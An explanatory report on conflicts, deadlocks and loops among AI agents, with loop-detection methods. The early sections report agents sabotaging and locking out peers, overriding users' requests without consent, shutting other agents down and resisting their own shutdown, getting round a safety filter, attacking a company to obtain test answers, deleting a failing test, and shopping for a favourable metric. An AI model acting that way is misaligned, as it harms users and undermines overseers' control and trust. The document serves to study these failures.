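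Agents in a conflict don't necessarily do better once they know about each other. In Anthropic's test, the agents discovered each other but mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. The mistake is understandable, because an agent saw its work disappear soon after each success, and when it defended itself, the others' responses looked like further attacks.

The agents also couldn't stay out of each other's way, because they all had to replace the same backend. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game together, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching each other's files.

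### How the runs ended

The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | Why the conflict stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | The others could no longer change the backend |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | Only one agent was still working on the backend |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution | They stood down or accepted another way to decide |
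| Not settled | The agents were still in conflict after four hours | It stopped only because the run was over |

Mythos 5, the most capable of the models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code checking, puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. With 120 runs per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the older models is too large to be due to chance alone.

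The newer models also settled sooner. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unsettled after four. A quick settlement can still be a bad one, because a lockout in the first ten minutes also counts as a settlement. Anthropic found that the ability to make peace didn't simply improve with a model's other abilities, and warned that more capable models can also resort to force sooner.

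### How agents left the loop

In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The researchers had given them no way to talk to each other, so the agents left messages in files and in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised for the sabotage, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

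An attacker might give up if an agent's defences hold, but another agent will keep trying because it, like the first, is following its user's instructions. Stronger defences are therefore likely to prolong the conflict. When an agent recognises this kind of conflict, it makes sense to ask the people who gave the instructions which one should win, since only they can properly settle it.

An agent can recognise a loop and still consider escalating the conflict. A Mythos Preview agent foresaw "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable", in which the agents would keep replacing each other's versions until the live system stopped working. It saw this as a reason to consider locking the others out, even though it thought they might be real colleagues.

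Anthropic suspects that making peace depends on whether a model considers what the others are thinking and how they will react, and whether it will stop and defer to a person when its instructions are ambiguous. The researchers attribute the older models' escalation to their failure to consider the others' goals. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. A more direct test would be to tell the agents from the start that the others had different instructions. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 still fought as much, the explanation would need to change.

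Asking for a person has drawbacks too, because the migration has to wait until somebody replies, and the three users may then need to agree on a language. If the request arrives at night, the agents could be idle for hours. That is still better than hours of sabotage, provided that all three agents wait.

### Lockouts and contests behind the truces

The 98% figure counts runs by how they ended, and in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the truce came only after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. Those truces depended on the agent in control choosing to give it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives a reason not to rely on that choice, reporting that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. For anyone running a real server, the share of runs with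 any lockout matters as much as the share that ended in a truce.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest they arranged themselves. They compared the application's performance in each language and used the winning language for the backend. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust proposed an objective test while reasoning that Rust would probably win it. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because it gives the desired result. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

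*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that this truce failed two of the three users, whose requests were dropped when the agents made a deal. But the users wanted three different languages for one backend, so at least two of them would have been disappointed however the conflict ended. The stronger objection is that the agents made the choice themselves. They agreed to judge the versions on performance without asking the users what mattered to them. A user might want Go because the company's programmers already know it, and a performance test wouldn't take that into account.

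The same critique recommends that someone other than the agents judge whether a task is complete. It also points out that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before the work began.

Training agents to give way is risky because an agent that readily drops its user's instructions to avoid conflict may also be easier for other agents to lead astray. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains the risk in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and wants agents that avoid needless conflict but stay focused on their own task when a group is doing something wrong. In a recent incident, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and one agent's reasoning cited its peers' actions as grounds for continuing.

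### How far the result carries over

Anthropic's researchers created the conflict themselves, so their results show how agents behave in a conflict but not how often real agents get into one. The researchers also gave every agent enough control over the server to lock out the others. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that ordinary use rarely combines such broad permissions with contradictory tasks, which makes the experiment more like a stress test.

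In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jeremiah Fowler, an outside security expert, warned that agents with overlapping tasks might see each other as obstacles and get into a loop. He recommended giving agents only the permissions their task requires. This would prevent many lockouts, but it wouldn't necessarily end the loop. Each agent in the experiment had to replace the backend, so it would still need permission to do that, and that permission alone would let it undo another agent's migration. Some conflicts might even last longer if no agent could end them by force.

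The result is harder to apply elsewhere because the agents were identical copies of a model, and copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. This similarity could have made the fights worse, since all three agents might escalate at once, or made truces easier, since an offer that seemed fair to one copy would probably seem fair to the others. A mixed group might do better or worse, but a truce needs every agent to agree, so it can't be more likely than agreement by the least willing one. For example, two Mythos 5 agents might be unable to make peace with a Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept fighting.

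The test used only Claude models, but there is some evidence that related problems occur more widely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and found that some agents overrode other users' requests.

Mythos 5 may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, it suspects this somewhat more often than many recent Claude models. This probably doesn't explain most of the truces, because its behaviour in other evaluations didn't change dramatically when researchers tried to reduce its awareness of being tested. But nobody seems to have checked this explanation in this experiment, and Anthropic published the work as a blog post without code, which makes it harder for others to check.

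Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the case. The company has separately described one unplanned fight between agents. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some took steps to get around a safety filter that they wrongly blamed for the shutdowns.

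These agents' instructions were compatible, because one agent solving its problem doesn't prevent another from solving a different one. They were competing for the resources they needed to do the work. This was a single incident, but it suggests that agents that need the same limited resource can end up in a similar conflict even when their instructions don't contradict each other.

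## Agents that wait for each other

Two agents that need the same things can wait their turn instead of fighting over them. But if each is waiting for something the other has, neither will act again.

### The four conditions for a deadlock

Suppose assistant A is editing a project plan and needs the team calendar to put dates in it. Assistant B is editing the calendar and needs the plan to see which meetings to book. Each holds on to its own document until it gets the other one, so both wait.

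*System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur in a computer that runs several tasks at once. Removing any one of them prevents the deadlock.

| Condition | In the example | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one assistant at a time can edit the plan or the calendar | Let both edit at once |
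| Holding while waiting | A keeps the plan while it waits for the calendar, and B does the reverse | Make each assistant request both before it starts |
| No forced release | Nothing takes the plan from A or the calendar from B | Make an assistant give up what it has when it can't get the rest |
| Circular waiting | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make every assistant take the plan before the calendar |

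Each remedy has drawbacks. Some things aren't safe for two assistants to edit at once, and an assistant that requests everything in advance may keep the calendar idle for an hour before using it. Giving things up works only if the assistant can save its half-finished work and resume later. A and B might also both give up and try again at the same moment, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. A lock that expires similarly forces an assistant to release what it holds.

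A fixed order works for any number of agents. Everything they might need is given a number, and an agent may request only things with a higher number than anything it already has. If one agent is waiting for something another agent has, the second agent can only be waiting for something with a higher number. The numbers rise along the chain of waiting agents, so the chain can never come back to where it started.

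### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph makes circular waiting easy to see. Each agent is a dot, and an arrow runs from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. In the example, arrows run from A to B and from B to A, forming a cycle. If B already had everything it needed, there would be only the arrow from A to B. B would finish and release the calendar, and A could continue.

A cycle can be longer, as when A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. If no agent waits for more than one other, checking for a cycle is simple. The check starts at any waiting agent and moves from each agent to the one it waits for. Within N steps, where N is the number of agents, it must reach an agent that isn't waiting or return to one it has already visited. If it returns to one, the agents in that cycle are deadlocked.

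Coffman and colleagues draw a version of the diagram with resources as the dots. They report that when there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, there is a deadlock if and only if the diagram contains a cycle. When some resources are interchangeable, there can be a cycle without a deadlock. Suppose A has the plan and needs either of two identical test servers, B has one server and needs the plan, and C is using the other server. A and B each need something the other has, but when C finishes, A can take C's server, complete its work and release the plan to B.

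To draw the arrows, the software needs a record of who is waiting for whom. It can make one when a program requests a lock, but an agent may just write "I'll wait to hear from you" without requesting a lock.

### When each agent wants the other to confirm first

Assistants can deadlock without locking anything. Suppose two assistants, A and B, are arranging dinner for their users. A's user has said not to book a table until the other person confirms, and B's user has said not to confirm until there is a booking. Each assistant asks the other to go first. The wait-for graph has the same cycle as before, but here each agent is holding back an answer.

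*The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent*, an engineer's blog post, gives a similar, hypothetical example. One agent asks another to find a document. The second needs a clarification before it can search, but the first won't reply until it has the document. According to the post, most software for running groups of agents has no way to represent that an agent is blocked, so it may list the run as "in progress" until a person notices.

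Some software would list both runs as finished, because a reply such as "Let me know once your user has confirmed" contains no tool call, which ends the run. If each such reply starts a new run of the other agent, the two may ask each other to confirm over and over instead of deadlocking.

If its user allows it, A could solve the problem by provisionally booking a table that it can cancel without charge. B could then confirm, and neither user would risk much.

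### Why copies of one model get stuck

Two agents on a shared browser tab need exactly one of them to wait. If neither waits, they keep replacing each other's page, and if both wait, nothing happens. Suppose each waits with probability q, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one waits is

2q(1 − q).

The chance that an attempt ends the standoff is highest at q = 0.5, where the agents need two attempts on average. At q = 0.99, the chance is about 2% and they need about 50 attempts. At q = 1, both agents wait forever. The agents do best when their choices are hard to predict, but copies of one model tend to make the same choice.

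In Anthropic's experiment with agents building a game, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", although they could have used almost any name. Two of those 30 agents picked at random would have the same branch name at least 35% of the time. Anthropic explains that only the model, the surrounding software and the context distinguish one agent from another, so agents that share all three act alike. It expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

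Acting alike can also overload whatever the agents are waiting for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often might help one agent get ahead, but when they all do it, none of them gains and most of the requests are refused. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate.

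An agent might try to avoid a tie by working out what its copy will do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games without communicating. Each copy knew that the other players ran the same model. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

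Many of the small open models did well when the players had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models in the test, came close to the best outcome in both kinds of game, so copies of a model don't always make the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the difference between the commercial and open models came from the models and how much from the services that ran them.

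Other experiments suggest that trying to predict what the copy will do is unreliable. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that tried to predict an identical partner only reproduced their own uncertainty about which of several equally good options to pick. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which agents coordinated worse after learning that their partner was an identical copy. Agents tended to treat their chosen convention as the only natural one. They also often failed to agree on an ordering, so it is safer for a developer to supply the fixed order that prevents deadlocks than to let agents invent one.

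Larger groups can get stuck when every agent corrects the same mistake. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the total falls by 50 and is too low. Most groups running a small Llama model swung back and forth like this. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, often noticed that they were oscillating, but some still couldn't decide what to do.

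### The dining philosophers

Programmers have used the dining philosophers problem to study deadlock since the 1960s. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and waits for one that a neighbour holds, so the wait-for graph is a ring.

In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a copy of the same model played each philosopher. At every step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. It could see only which forks it held and whether the ones beside it were free. In some games the philosophers all chose at once, and in others they took turns and could see the result of earlier moves. The table shows how often games with five philosophers ended in deadlock.

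| Model | All at once, no messages | All at once, one message per step | Taking turns, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | Not reported | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 games, so small differences mean little. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, when the philosophers acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each served about 50% more meals than random choice did.

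The transcripts show how good reasoning can lead to deadlock. In one game, three copies of GPT-5.2 each decided that a "consistent order" would help and took the fork on its right first. A consistent order prevents deadlock if all the agents follow the same order of forks, but the fork on the right was a different one for each copy.

Taking turns gave each philosopher a chance to react and eliminated deadlocks for three of the five models. Claude still got stuck in 60% of games, mainly because it waited too much. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked games, compared with about 11% for Gemini in games that went well. In Claude's stuck games, no philosopher got two forks, and none released the one it had.

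Sending a message at each step didn't reliably help any model and seems to have hurt GPT-5.2. Messages arrived one step late, after the sender had already acted, and GPT-5.2's philosophers did what they had announced only 29% of the time. With turn-taking, messages made little difference to GPT-5.2, which never deadlocked with five philosophers and deadlocked 10% of the time with three.

Discussion before anyone moved worked much better. With three rounds, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero in 20 games, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the philosophers remember the last few steps made no detectable difference.

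Adding a paragraph to the instructions also brought Gemini's deadlock rate to zero and added almost no overhead. It told even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that misses it waits with empty hands, so the ring can't form. This produced the most meals of any five-seat arrangement. Advice to wait a turn or two at random also prevented deadlocks, but the philosophers ate much less. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested these remedies only on Gemini, and with 20 games the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

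The number of seats matters too. If each philosopher reaches left with probability p and right otherwise, the chance that all N reach the same way on the first move is

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.9, this is 73% for three philosophers, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The measured deadlock rates also fell as philosophers were added. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of games with three philosophers and 25% with five, and Gemini in 90% with five and 10% with ten. Two assistants on one tab may therefore be more likely to deadlock than a large group.

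### One agent for each user

The philosophers all had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues studied agents whose users wanted different things but could reasonably compromise. They tested up to five models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max) in 77 scenarios across four environments. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator (one agent serving every user) with a team with one agent per user. They tested teams with and without messaging, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times. The table gives the results for Opus 5.

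| What the users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget of tokens for overnight jobs | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best plan | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added in time, compared with the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
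| A group meal order or trip booking | One user's particular request honoured | 88% | 44% |

Without messages, teams did far worse on the budget, where Opus 5 reached 7%, and rarely honoured the request in group orders. But at the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messages, perhaps because they could still share information through patients' notes.

In larger budget teams, a smaller share of the agents ever acted. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen, that share fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of the GPT-5.6 models. Sonnet 5 teams therefore averaged 2.6 active agents out of four, but only 1.6 out of sixteen.

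Doing nothing used up tokens because the jobs started automatically. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. Left alone, the jobs would have used up the budget in a little over five hours, before any of them had finished. The agents had to cancel some jobs early so that others could finish, but each agent's user wanted their own jobs done. Paliskara and colleagues think the stalling is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

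In the budget scenarios, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. This behavior usually went with higher scores because cancelling a job freed tokens for the rest, though the users whose jobs were cancelled might still object.

In the group orders, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In one scenario, a user with coeliac disease asked for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the others could eat well on the shared budget. An override would be an edit that removed the sides or added an expensive dish for that user. Most runs had few overrides, but one with Sonnet 5 had 519. Agents could hardly make an order worse 519 times unless something kept improving it in between, so some were probably reversing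 each other's edits.

### Repairs that worked

For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In the best versions, the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per token used. These versions beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

Adding a lead agent without setting priorities could make things worse. In the hardest code-queue scenario, it lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Giving the agents a list of changes ranked by importance, with no lead, raised the score to 97%. With the same list, Sonnet 5's agents reached 67%, but 95% when the instructions also said that the lowest-ranked change was dropped and its agent should stand down. Each of these arrangements had only five runs, except one that had four.

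At the clinic, agents often put an urgent patient on a waiting list or booked a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Telling agents to book the patient before ending the call and to act on information from relatives raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both beat their coordinators, which didn't receive these instructions. The budget lead also had more guidance than its coordinator, so neither result shows that a team is better than an equally well-instructed single agent.

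Group orders failed for a simpler reason. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of runs it placed the order before reading it. The researchers blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, then reran cases that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them and Sonnet 5 in 62%. When the same cases were rerun unchanged, the rates were 46% and 30%, because outcomes vary by chance. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun.

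House rules against checking out early and changing other people's items had a limited effect. Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests with the rules, up from 44% without them, but an override still occurred in 73% of runs.

The message check is unlikely to cause a deadlock because an agent can read its own messages without anyone's help. The researchers also tried a stricter version that added notes to the order and required every user's agent to approve that user's items. It succeeded in 79% of the rerun cases for Opus 5 and 72% for Sonnet 5, though the gain over the message check alone could be due to chance. Required approvals add arrows to the wait-for graph, from the agent placing the order to all the others. If one of those agents had already stopped, or was waiting for the order to go through before approving its user's meal, the order would never be placed.

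## How a loop is detected while it runs

The code checker built by Hou and colleagues looks for possible loops before a program runs. A runtime detector instead reads the record of what agents are doing and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a loop. It has only the steps taken so far, so it can't prove that a run will never end. Waiting for more repetitions makes false alarms rarer but lets a real loop run longer. Deadlocked agents take no steps, so detecting a deadlock requires a different record, such as the wait-for graph.

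### Why the agent may not notice

*Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a very simple loop in which Google's browser agent kept taking screenshots of an unchanging page. The screenshots were bit-for-bit identical and the page's structure stayed the same, but the agent continued until it ran out of tokens or hit a time limit. The user who wrote the post thought the agent might be waiting for a visual confirmation it already had, but this is a guess, since the post includes no log.

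A program that compared each screenshot with the previous one would have detected the repetition at the second screenshot. An identical screenshot gives the agent nothing new to act on. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests this explanation for loops in an agent that worked on a mechanical puzzle. When the agent failed to move a joint, the puzzle looked the same, so nothing in the next observation pointed to a different move. The agent looped less often when its observations contained random errors, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

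An agent may also have lost the record of what it did. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 300 points in its runs, having it choose its next action with and without the record of its latest tool call. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Summarising the history can remove such records. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks with its full history and in 57% when it summarised older steps. On tasks long enough to need summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping rate rose from 33% to 62%.

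But keeping the record isn't enough to prevent loops. In a quarter of its runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, the manual for a detector used with agents that operate a screen, concludes that software outside the model has to detect the loop.

### Counting repeated steps

The simplest detector counts how often an agent takes the same action on the same page. For each action, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the action and the page, rather than the whole page. The same input always gives the same hash, and different inputs almost never share one.

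```
recent = []
for each step:
    mark = hash(step.action, step.page)
    add mark to recent
    keep only the last W marks
    if mark appears in recent at least R times:
        raise an alarm
```

Suppose two agents on a shared tab produce the log page1, page2, page1, page2, where each entry is an action that opened that page. With a window of four actions (W = 4) and an alarm on the second occurrence of a page (R = 2), the detector raises the alarm at step 3, when page1 appears again. But an agent that left page1 to look something up on page2 and then came back would also trigger the alarm. Raising R to 3 would prevent that, but the window would have to grow too, because four alternating steps include each page only twice.

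A loop of k different steps puts at most W/k copies of any one step, rounded up, in a window of W steps. If the detector requires R copies and R is higher than that, it will never find the loop. *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, a change to the coding agent Crush, checks whether any step occurs more than five times in the last ten. Its tests confirm that six copies trigger detection and five do not. Two alternating steps fill the window with exactly five copies each, so the rule would miss them however long they went on.

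Chen and colleagues count a repeated call as a loop only if it returns an observation the agent has already received from that call. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 30% of repeated calls returned something new, and a detector that hashed only the calls would have flagged those too. Their rule also ignores differences in spacing and argument order.

Observations often contain irrelevant details that change. If a page shows the time to the second, every screenshot gets a new hash and the detector never finds a repeat. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* leaves out details such as running time and process ID when it compares the results of commands.

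ras-agent, a small open-source package, uses a rougher fingerprint made from a page's address, title, number of clickable elements and length of text. A clock on the page no longer matters, because 10:41 and 10:42 are the same length. Unfortunately, $500 and $700 are also the same length, so an agent watching a ticket price could appear stuck at the moment the price changed.

### Finding a cycle

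A second method uses the order of steps. It compares the last k marks with the k marks before them, for every k up to a maximum K.

```
after each step:
    for k = 1 to K:
        if there are at least 2k marks
           and the last k equal the k before them:
            raise an alarm for a cycle of length k
```

On the same log, the detector finds no match at step 3, because page1 differs from page2 and there are too few marks to try k = 2. At step 4, the last two marks are page1, page2, the same as the two before them, so it reports a cycle of length 2. This is one step later than the counting rule, but the agent that went back to page1 once would not have triggered the detector.

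This version misses any cycle longer than K. *TIDE* (2026), which measures loops in agents' runs, avoids choosing a K. It hashes every state, and when a state recurs, it treats the steps since that state's earlier appearance as a possible cycle. It counts them as a cycle only if the same steps came immediately before them and they contain no smaller cycle.

A rule that compares each group of steps with the group before it can miss a loop if one stray step interrupts the pattern. In the log `page1, page2, page1, wait, page2`, no group of steps matches the one before it. Two agents would often produce logs like this because they act at irregular intervals. Counting how often each page appears still gives two for each, which is a reason to use both rules.

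Harmless steps can form cycles too. If an agent plays a game by pressing one of four arrow keys at random, two presses will match the two before them one time in 16. Requiring three copies in a row cuts this to one in 256, but a real cycle then runs 50% longer before it is detected. Adding the game's screen to the hash would usually work better, since the screen changes as the player moves.

### One agent's log and the joint log

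The log a detector reads matters as much as the rule it uses. In the reconstructed trace of the Cursor conflict, agent A opens page1 at 0, 12 and 30 seconds, and agent B opens page2 at 3 and 21 seconds. If this pattern continues, the time of the cycle rule's first alarm depends on which log the detector reads.

| Log | Repeating part | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pages opened in the tab, by either agent | page1, page2 | 21 seconds |
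| B's steps | Open page2, click, error | 33 seconds |
| A's steps | Open page1, click, error | 42 seconds |
| Every step by both agents, in order | All six of the steps above, interleaved | 42 seconds |

Merging the two transcripts doesn't reveal the loop any sooner than A's log alone, because the merged cycle is longer. The tab's record reveals it sooner because it contains only the changes that matter. If it also includes who made each change, it shows what keeps replacing each page, which neither agent could work out from its own log.

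An individual transcript may also contain no repetition. If the two assistants that disagree about "3 May" start each run with an empty context, 40 rounds produce 80 transcripts, each with one correction.

When OpenClaw can identify the current run, it counts repeated calls only within that run. This stops its regular half-hourly checks from adding up to a false alarm. But if each agent's reply starts a new run of the other, neither agent's count builds up. A detector attached to the page or document doesn't have this problem. It also works when the agents come from different companies and nobody can read both transcripts, and it keeps its record when an agent summarises its own history.

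However, a record of changes can't replace the agents' logs. The loop in Google's browser agent would leave no trace in that record, because taking a screenshot changes nothing.

### Steps that repeat in meaning

An agent that writes "I'll try the Save button again" and then "Let me click Save once more" is repeating itself, but the two sentences have different hashes. A similarity detector uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

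(u · v) / (|u||v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies this idea to agents that revise an answer. Its rule stops them after two successive changes smaller than 0.06 on a scale of distance in meaning. In one example, the answer grew from 16 words to 82, then 110, then 162, and the changes measured 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The rule stopped the agents at the fourth draft, where a fixed limit would have allowed six. The last change made the answer nearly half as long again but barely altered its meaning, and a judge's quality score slipped from 0.64 to 0.62, so the extra words don't seem to have helped. But a rule like this could miss one new sentence that mattered.

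Versions that use less computation check commands. *Module loop_detect*, the documentation for a small code package, describes removing differences in options and quotation marks before comparing two commands. A separate check detects when different commands keep producing the same output.

Another model can also judge whether an agent is repeating itself. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), when an agent submitted three or more answers in a row without doing other work in between, GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers meant the same thing. If they did, the software ended the run. On one mathematics test, the researchers let the agent do other work between submissions and compared all of its answers.

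Similar steps are often useful. Chen and colleagues looked at near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With the full history, these occurred in 76% of Qwen3-8B's tasks and were somewhat more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed, while exact repeats were more common in failures.

Some loops happen in an agent's reasoning and never reach the log of actions. In *[BUG]The browser subagent has been getting stuck in an infinite reasoning loop*, a user posted the text of an agent deciding how to send a message. The agent considered clicking the button, pressing Enter, or using a script, but kept returning to the click in different words. A detector that reads only completed actions would have nothing to compare until the agent acted.

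### Measuring progress

The most direct approach is to measure what the steps achieve and ignore the steps themselves. The detector tracks a number, such as tests passed or form fields completed, and raises an alarm if the best value so far hasn't improved for m steps.

Using the best value instead of the latest one matters on a shared tab. If A keeps losing its form after the fourth field, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0. Four steps in every five look like progress, but the best value stays at 4. The rule still detects the loop if an agent varies its wording or its clicks.

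For two agents, the measure of progress has to cover both tasks. Priya's and Tom's assistants would each report success every time they moved the meeting, but the count of satisfied instructions would stay at one out of two, which is a sign of the loop.

For many tasks, it is hard to find a number that measures progress well. An agent may read code for an hour before it fixes its first test, so a detector with a small m would interrupt it. Agents can also improve the number without doing the work, as when an agent in Lee's study deleted a failing test. A detector could catch this case by also counting the tests. For research or writing, the number might have to be a model's rating of quality, and the detector would then repeat that model's mistakes.

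### Detectors in current software

The documentation for version 1.0 of the browser toolkit Browser Use, released in November 2026, describes no repeat detector. By default, a run ends after 100 model requests or 1,700 seconds. *All Parameters*, the Browser Use page that covers the earlier version, lists no loop-detection setting either. That version allowed three retries after errors, but this limit wouldn't stop a loop of successful screenshots because they produce no errors. The code may contain checks that the documentation leaves out.

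Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has several layers of loop detection. Comments in its code by Google (2025) describe a detector for repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, which users can switch off for a session. According to *loop_guard.rs* in koda-core, another agent package that copies the approach, the software prompts the model to take a step back after five identical tool calls in a row. If the model loops again, the software stops it.

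Two pages that keep replacing each other would never trigger that rule, because no call comes twice in a row. A slower check might catch them. After a certain number of turns, Gemini CLI has a model read the recent steps and judge whether the agent is stuck. A proposed revision would move the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and make the later ones less frequent. It would also tell the judging model to compare file names and line numbers, and to make an exception for an agent making the same kind of change across many files.

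OpenClaw's main detector keeps the last 30 tool calls and looks for repeated calls, polling (repeatedly checking whether something has changed) and two calls that alternate. It warns after 10 repetitions and blocks the next call after 20. It is off by default, and the documentation recommends it mainly for smaller models. A narrower check, on by default, watches the first three calls after OpenClaw summarises an overfull context and retries. It ends the run if all three calls are identical and return the same result.

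Other open-source packages use similar rules with very different numbers, among them Calute, PraisonAI and zeptoclaw.

| Software | What raises an alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| zeptoclaw | 3 unchanged screens in a row, or the same action 3 times in the last 8 | Alert |
| Calute | 3 identical calls or 4 alternations | Warning, then a more serious alarm at 5 or 6 |
| Gemini CLI, according to koda-core | 5 identical calls in a row | Advice to the model, then a stop |
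| Crush | More than 5 identical steps in the last 10 | Stop |
| AutoControl, in its example | 8 repetitions | Warning, then an abort at 15 |
| OpenClaw and PraisonAI | 10 repetitions in the last 30 calls | Warning, then a block at 20 |

None of this documentation gives a measured rate of false alarms or missed loops, so there is no evidence that 3 is a better threshold than 10. If an overloaded website fails half the time, independently on each attempt, an agent with a good reason to retry will fail three times in a row one time in eight, and ten times in a row about one time in a thousand. The higher threshold therefore avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but it lets a real loop waste seven more steps. Those steps may cost a few cents if they are clicks, but could be embarrassing if they are emails to a customer.

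### False alarms and slow loops

*How to disable loop detection?*, from late 2025, describes a user who asked Cursor's agent to play a game in the browser. The agent repeatedly pressed an arrow key and took a screenshot to see the result, until Cursor stopped it for "unrecoverable agent model looping". A member of Cursor's staff replied that this was valid behaviour that the detector had flagged as repetitive, and that users could not turn the detector off. The staff member suggested breaking the game into smaller steps or rewording the request.

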